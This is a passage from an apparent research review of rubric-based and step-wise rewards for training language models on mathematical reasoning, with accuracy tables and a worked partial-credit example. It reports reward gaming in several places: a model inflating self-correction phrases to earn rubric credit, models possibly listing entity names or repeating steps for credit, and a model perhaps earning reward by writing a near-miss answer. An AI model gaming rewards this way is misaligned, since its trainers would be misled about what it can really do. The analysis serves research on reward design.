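Half of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step. The table classifies each step only by whether the solution's final answer was right. A single rubric score would separate good solutions from bad ones differently, but it would still treat every step in a solution the same.

The 49.9% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. If every attempt in a group opens with the same correct step, the advantages for that step add up to zero, because the positive advantages from successful attempts cancel the negative ones from failed attempts. A correct step loses probability overall only if it appears mainly in attempts that score badly. Much of the mislabelling is therefore noise that averages out over many rollouts, though it can slow learning. The wrong steps in right answers average out less easily if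 the model makes the same mistake whenever it succeeds.

Xie and colleagues assign credit to individual steps instead. For each rubric criterion, the judge identifies the step it applies to. The method adds up the credit at each step, compares it with the same step in the group's other attempts, and adds the result to the usual advantage for the answer. Suppose one of four attempts is right, so its answer advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. At the second step, two attempts earn 0.4 in rubric credit and two earn nothing, which gives them +1 and −1. A failed attempt with a good second step then gets −0.58 + 1 = 0.42 for that step, so training encourages it. But a successful attempt with a poor second step gets 1.73 − 1 = 0.73, so training still encourages the poor step. The method also matches steps by number, although the second step of one solution may do something quite different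 from the second step of another.

They trained two models with this reward and compared it with several others. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent. DAPO is the fairest answer-only comparison, because the step-wise runs use its settings.

| Training | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| Answer only, GRPO | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| Answer only, DAPO | 67.26 | 72.31 |
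| Single rubric score | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Step-wise rubric credit | 72.53 | 75.81 |

The single rubric score beat DAPO by 1.7 and 0.8 points, and step-wise credit added another 3.6 and 2.8. With the larger model, about 85% of the gain from step-wise credit came from two benchmarks on which each model answered every problem only once. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were spread more evenly and were largest on AIME 2025 and on a set of olympiad problems, whose solutions take more steps.

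The evidence about the reasoning itself is weaker. On AIME 2025, 14 of 30 solutions from the step-wise model had a right answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29 from the single-score model. A difference of four problems could easily be due to chance.

In a larger sample of 960 solutions, the model trained on the single score used phrases of self-correction 25.4 times per solution on average, compared with 0.9 before training. Xie and colleagues explain that visible checking earns rubric credit whether or not it helps. By their definition, 48.1% of this model's solutions went round in loops, and only 24.2% of those were right, compared with 53.4% of the others. The share that looped was 26.5% with step-wise credit and 56.8% in the untrained model, so the single score didn't create the problem, although it seems to have changed its form.

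*V-Rubrics* assigns credit within a response in a similar way, for questions about images. The judge quotes the sentence that satisfies a criterion, and everything up to the end of that sentence gets the credit. In the paper's ablations, this design did better than a single score for the whole response.

### When should the reasoning count?

If a reward covers both answer and reasoning, the developer has to decide how to score a rollout when one is good and the other is bad. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trains models to answer questions from long documents, and gives credit for mentioning the entities, such as people and places, that link the evidence. A model could collect this credit by listing every name in the documents, so only rollouts with a right answer receive it. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a judge to score the reasoning separately from the result, so that a program that happens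 to pass doesn't raise the score of a bad plan. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) does almost the opposite, giving full marks whenever the final answer and all the intermediate results are correct, even if the rollout doesn't follow the expected steps, so that unusual but valid solutions aren't penalized.

When only right answers can earn credit for their reasoning, the reward distinguishes sound solutions from lucky guesses, but it provides no signal if every answer in a group is wrong. The gated rubric for image questions has this limitation. Crediting the reasoning behind wrong answers provides a signal for such groups, but doesn't address lucky guesses on its own.

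Clay and colleagues gave credit for the reasoning behind wrong answers on the mathematics problem in their experiments. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 for which

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so a pair is a solution if either factor is zero. The first case gives 67 pairs and the second 51, which makes 118. Both cases include x = y = 0, so the correct count is 117.

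An answer of 117 earns 1, and 118 earns 0.6 because it suggests that the model did everything except remove the duplicate. For any other answer, a 32-billion-parameter judge model checks the reasoning for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, which also add up to 0.6. The later milestones are worth more to encourage the model to continue past the easy steps.

A rollout then loses 0.5 if it doesn't put its answer in the required form, and 0.3 if it keeps repeating itself without reaching 117. The second deduction is meant to stop a model from restating early steps for credit. Each milestone counts only once, so repetition could help only by making the judge more likely to notice a step. A rollout that reaches the first three milestones and then keeps repeating itself would score 0.20 − 0.3 = −0.1, which the formula raises to 0.

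Clay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single problem. With an all-or-nothing reward, its solve rate on that problem rose from 3.9% to 10.2%. With a graded reward, it reached 92.2%, and they report that the model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference. Because they tested on the training problem and used milestones made for it, the result shows that partial credit can lead a model to a rare solution, but not that it improves reasoning in general.

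The graded reward also does not depend on the reasoning when the answer is 117 or 118. A model that reaches 118 by unsound steps earns 0.6, the same as one that forgets the duplicate. This makes another result hard to interpret. Clay and colleagues first trained a version of the model to avoid the correct solution. With the graded reward, it never answered 117, but its average reward rose to about 0.6. They conclude that it had relearned the intermediate steps. It may have, but a model that had only learned to write 118 would earn the same reward.

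### Pass rates, binary rewards and the quality of reasoning

No study appears to have directly compared reasoning quality under pass-rate and binary rewards. Li and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but they measured full passes and examined the programs, not the reasoning that preceded them. Their two policies solved nearly the same training problems but may have reasoned about them differently.

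The missing study wouldn't need new training methods. Researchers could sample solutions to new problems from finished policies like these, then have people or several language models assess the reasoning without seeing the test results or knowing which reward each policy was trained on. They would need to compare programs that pass the same number of tests, since otherwise a policy would seem to reason better just because it solved more problems. They could also cut the reasoning short, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did, to see whether the program depends on it.

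The argument about V(c) suggests that pass rates should favour special-case reasoning most on problems where a few special cases satisfy many of the tests and the general method rarely works in full. If special cases satisfy hardly any tests, a pass rate should favour the general method, as a reward for passing every test does. On problems that the policy never solves, only the pass rate would favour the general method.
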